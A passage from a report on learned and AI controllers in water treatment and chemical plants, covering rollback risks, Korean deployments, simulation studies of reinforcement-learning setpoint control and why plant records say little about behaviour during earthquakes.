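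Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version. It is quick, but that version may no longer fit the plant. If a crew has since fitted a sensor with a different range, the old policy could misread every signal from it. Rolling back from an April version to a February one could bring back the zero dose. In an emergency, the fallback controller should take over first, so staff have time to check the old version on current readings before installing it.

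### Other plants

South Korea seems to have gone furthest with AI in water treatment. MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* reports that the public company K-water uses autonomous AI systems at 44 treatment plants. The American Water Works Association visited one at Hwaseong, where AI controls inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration. The city of Daejeon planned to begin full operation of automatic coagulant dosing in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. These accounts don't establish that the systems use reinforcement learning, and some of the systems may only predict a dose from past data.

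MakinaRocks, which sells AI software, also reports that K-water's operators have had trouble understanding why the AI recommends what it does. Its remedy is a language model that explains the recommendations in ordinary words. That could help, but a fluent explanation may not match the calculation that produced the recommendation. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes another Korean project, in which seven models predict the best dose each hour and a simulated plant tests it before the real plant receives it.

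None of these accounts describes a serious failure in service, but this is weak reassurance because suppliers and owners have little reason to publicise one. Researchers report problems more openly in simulation studies. *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning Based WRRF Control Optimization* compares four algorithms that choose an oxygen setpoint for a simulated wastewater plant. Two never met the limits on the water leaving the plant. A third met them but tended to jump between very low and very high setpoints, which would wear out real equipment. The fourth behaved much like conventional control and cut costs by 1.8%. A policy that chooses setpoints can still cause wear unless something limits how often the setpoint changes.

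### What these plants can't show about shaking

Earthquakes are common in Japan, so the Yokkaichi column has probably been through some in four years, but the published accounts mention none and give no vibration measurements. Even a complete record might be weak evidence, because these controllers act slowly. At North Anna, a controller that took one reading every 15 minutes would have had at most a 0.3% chance of taking one during the strong shaking, and a controller with Drayton Valley's five-minute readings would have had about a 1% chance. A plant could go through dozens of earthquakes without its policy ever acting on a reading taken during shaking. That is a good reason to give learned controllers slow tasks, but it also means that a clean record is almost no evidence about a pressure controller that reads its sensor ten times a second. Slow controllers also remain exposed to damage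 that outlasts the shaking, such as a blocked sensor tube.

A chemical company can also shut down a column after a strong earthquake and lose only some production, an option that a town's water utility may not have.

Plants that already run learned controllers could collect some of the missing evidence cheaply. They could bolt an accelerometer beside each controlled valve and store its readings with the controller's commands. Within months, these records would show whether the valve moves more when trucks or pumps shake it. Evidence about strong earthquakes would take much longer to collect, though plants in Japan would probably get it first.
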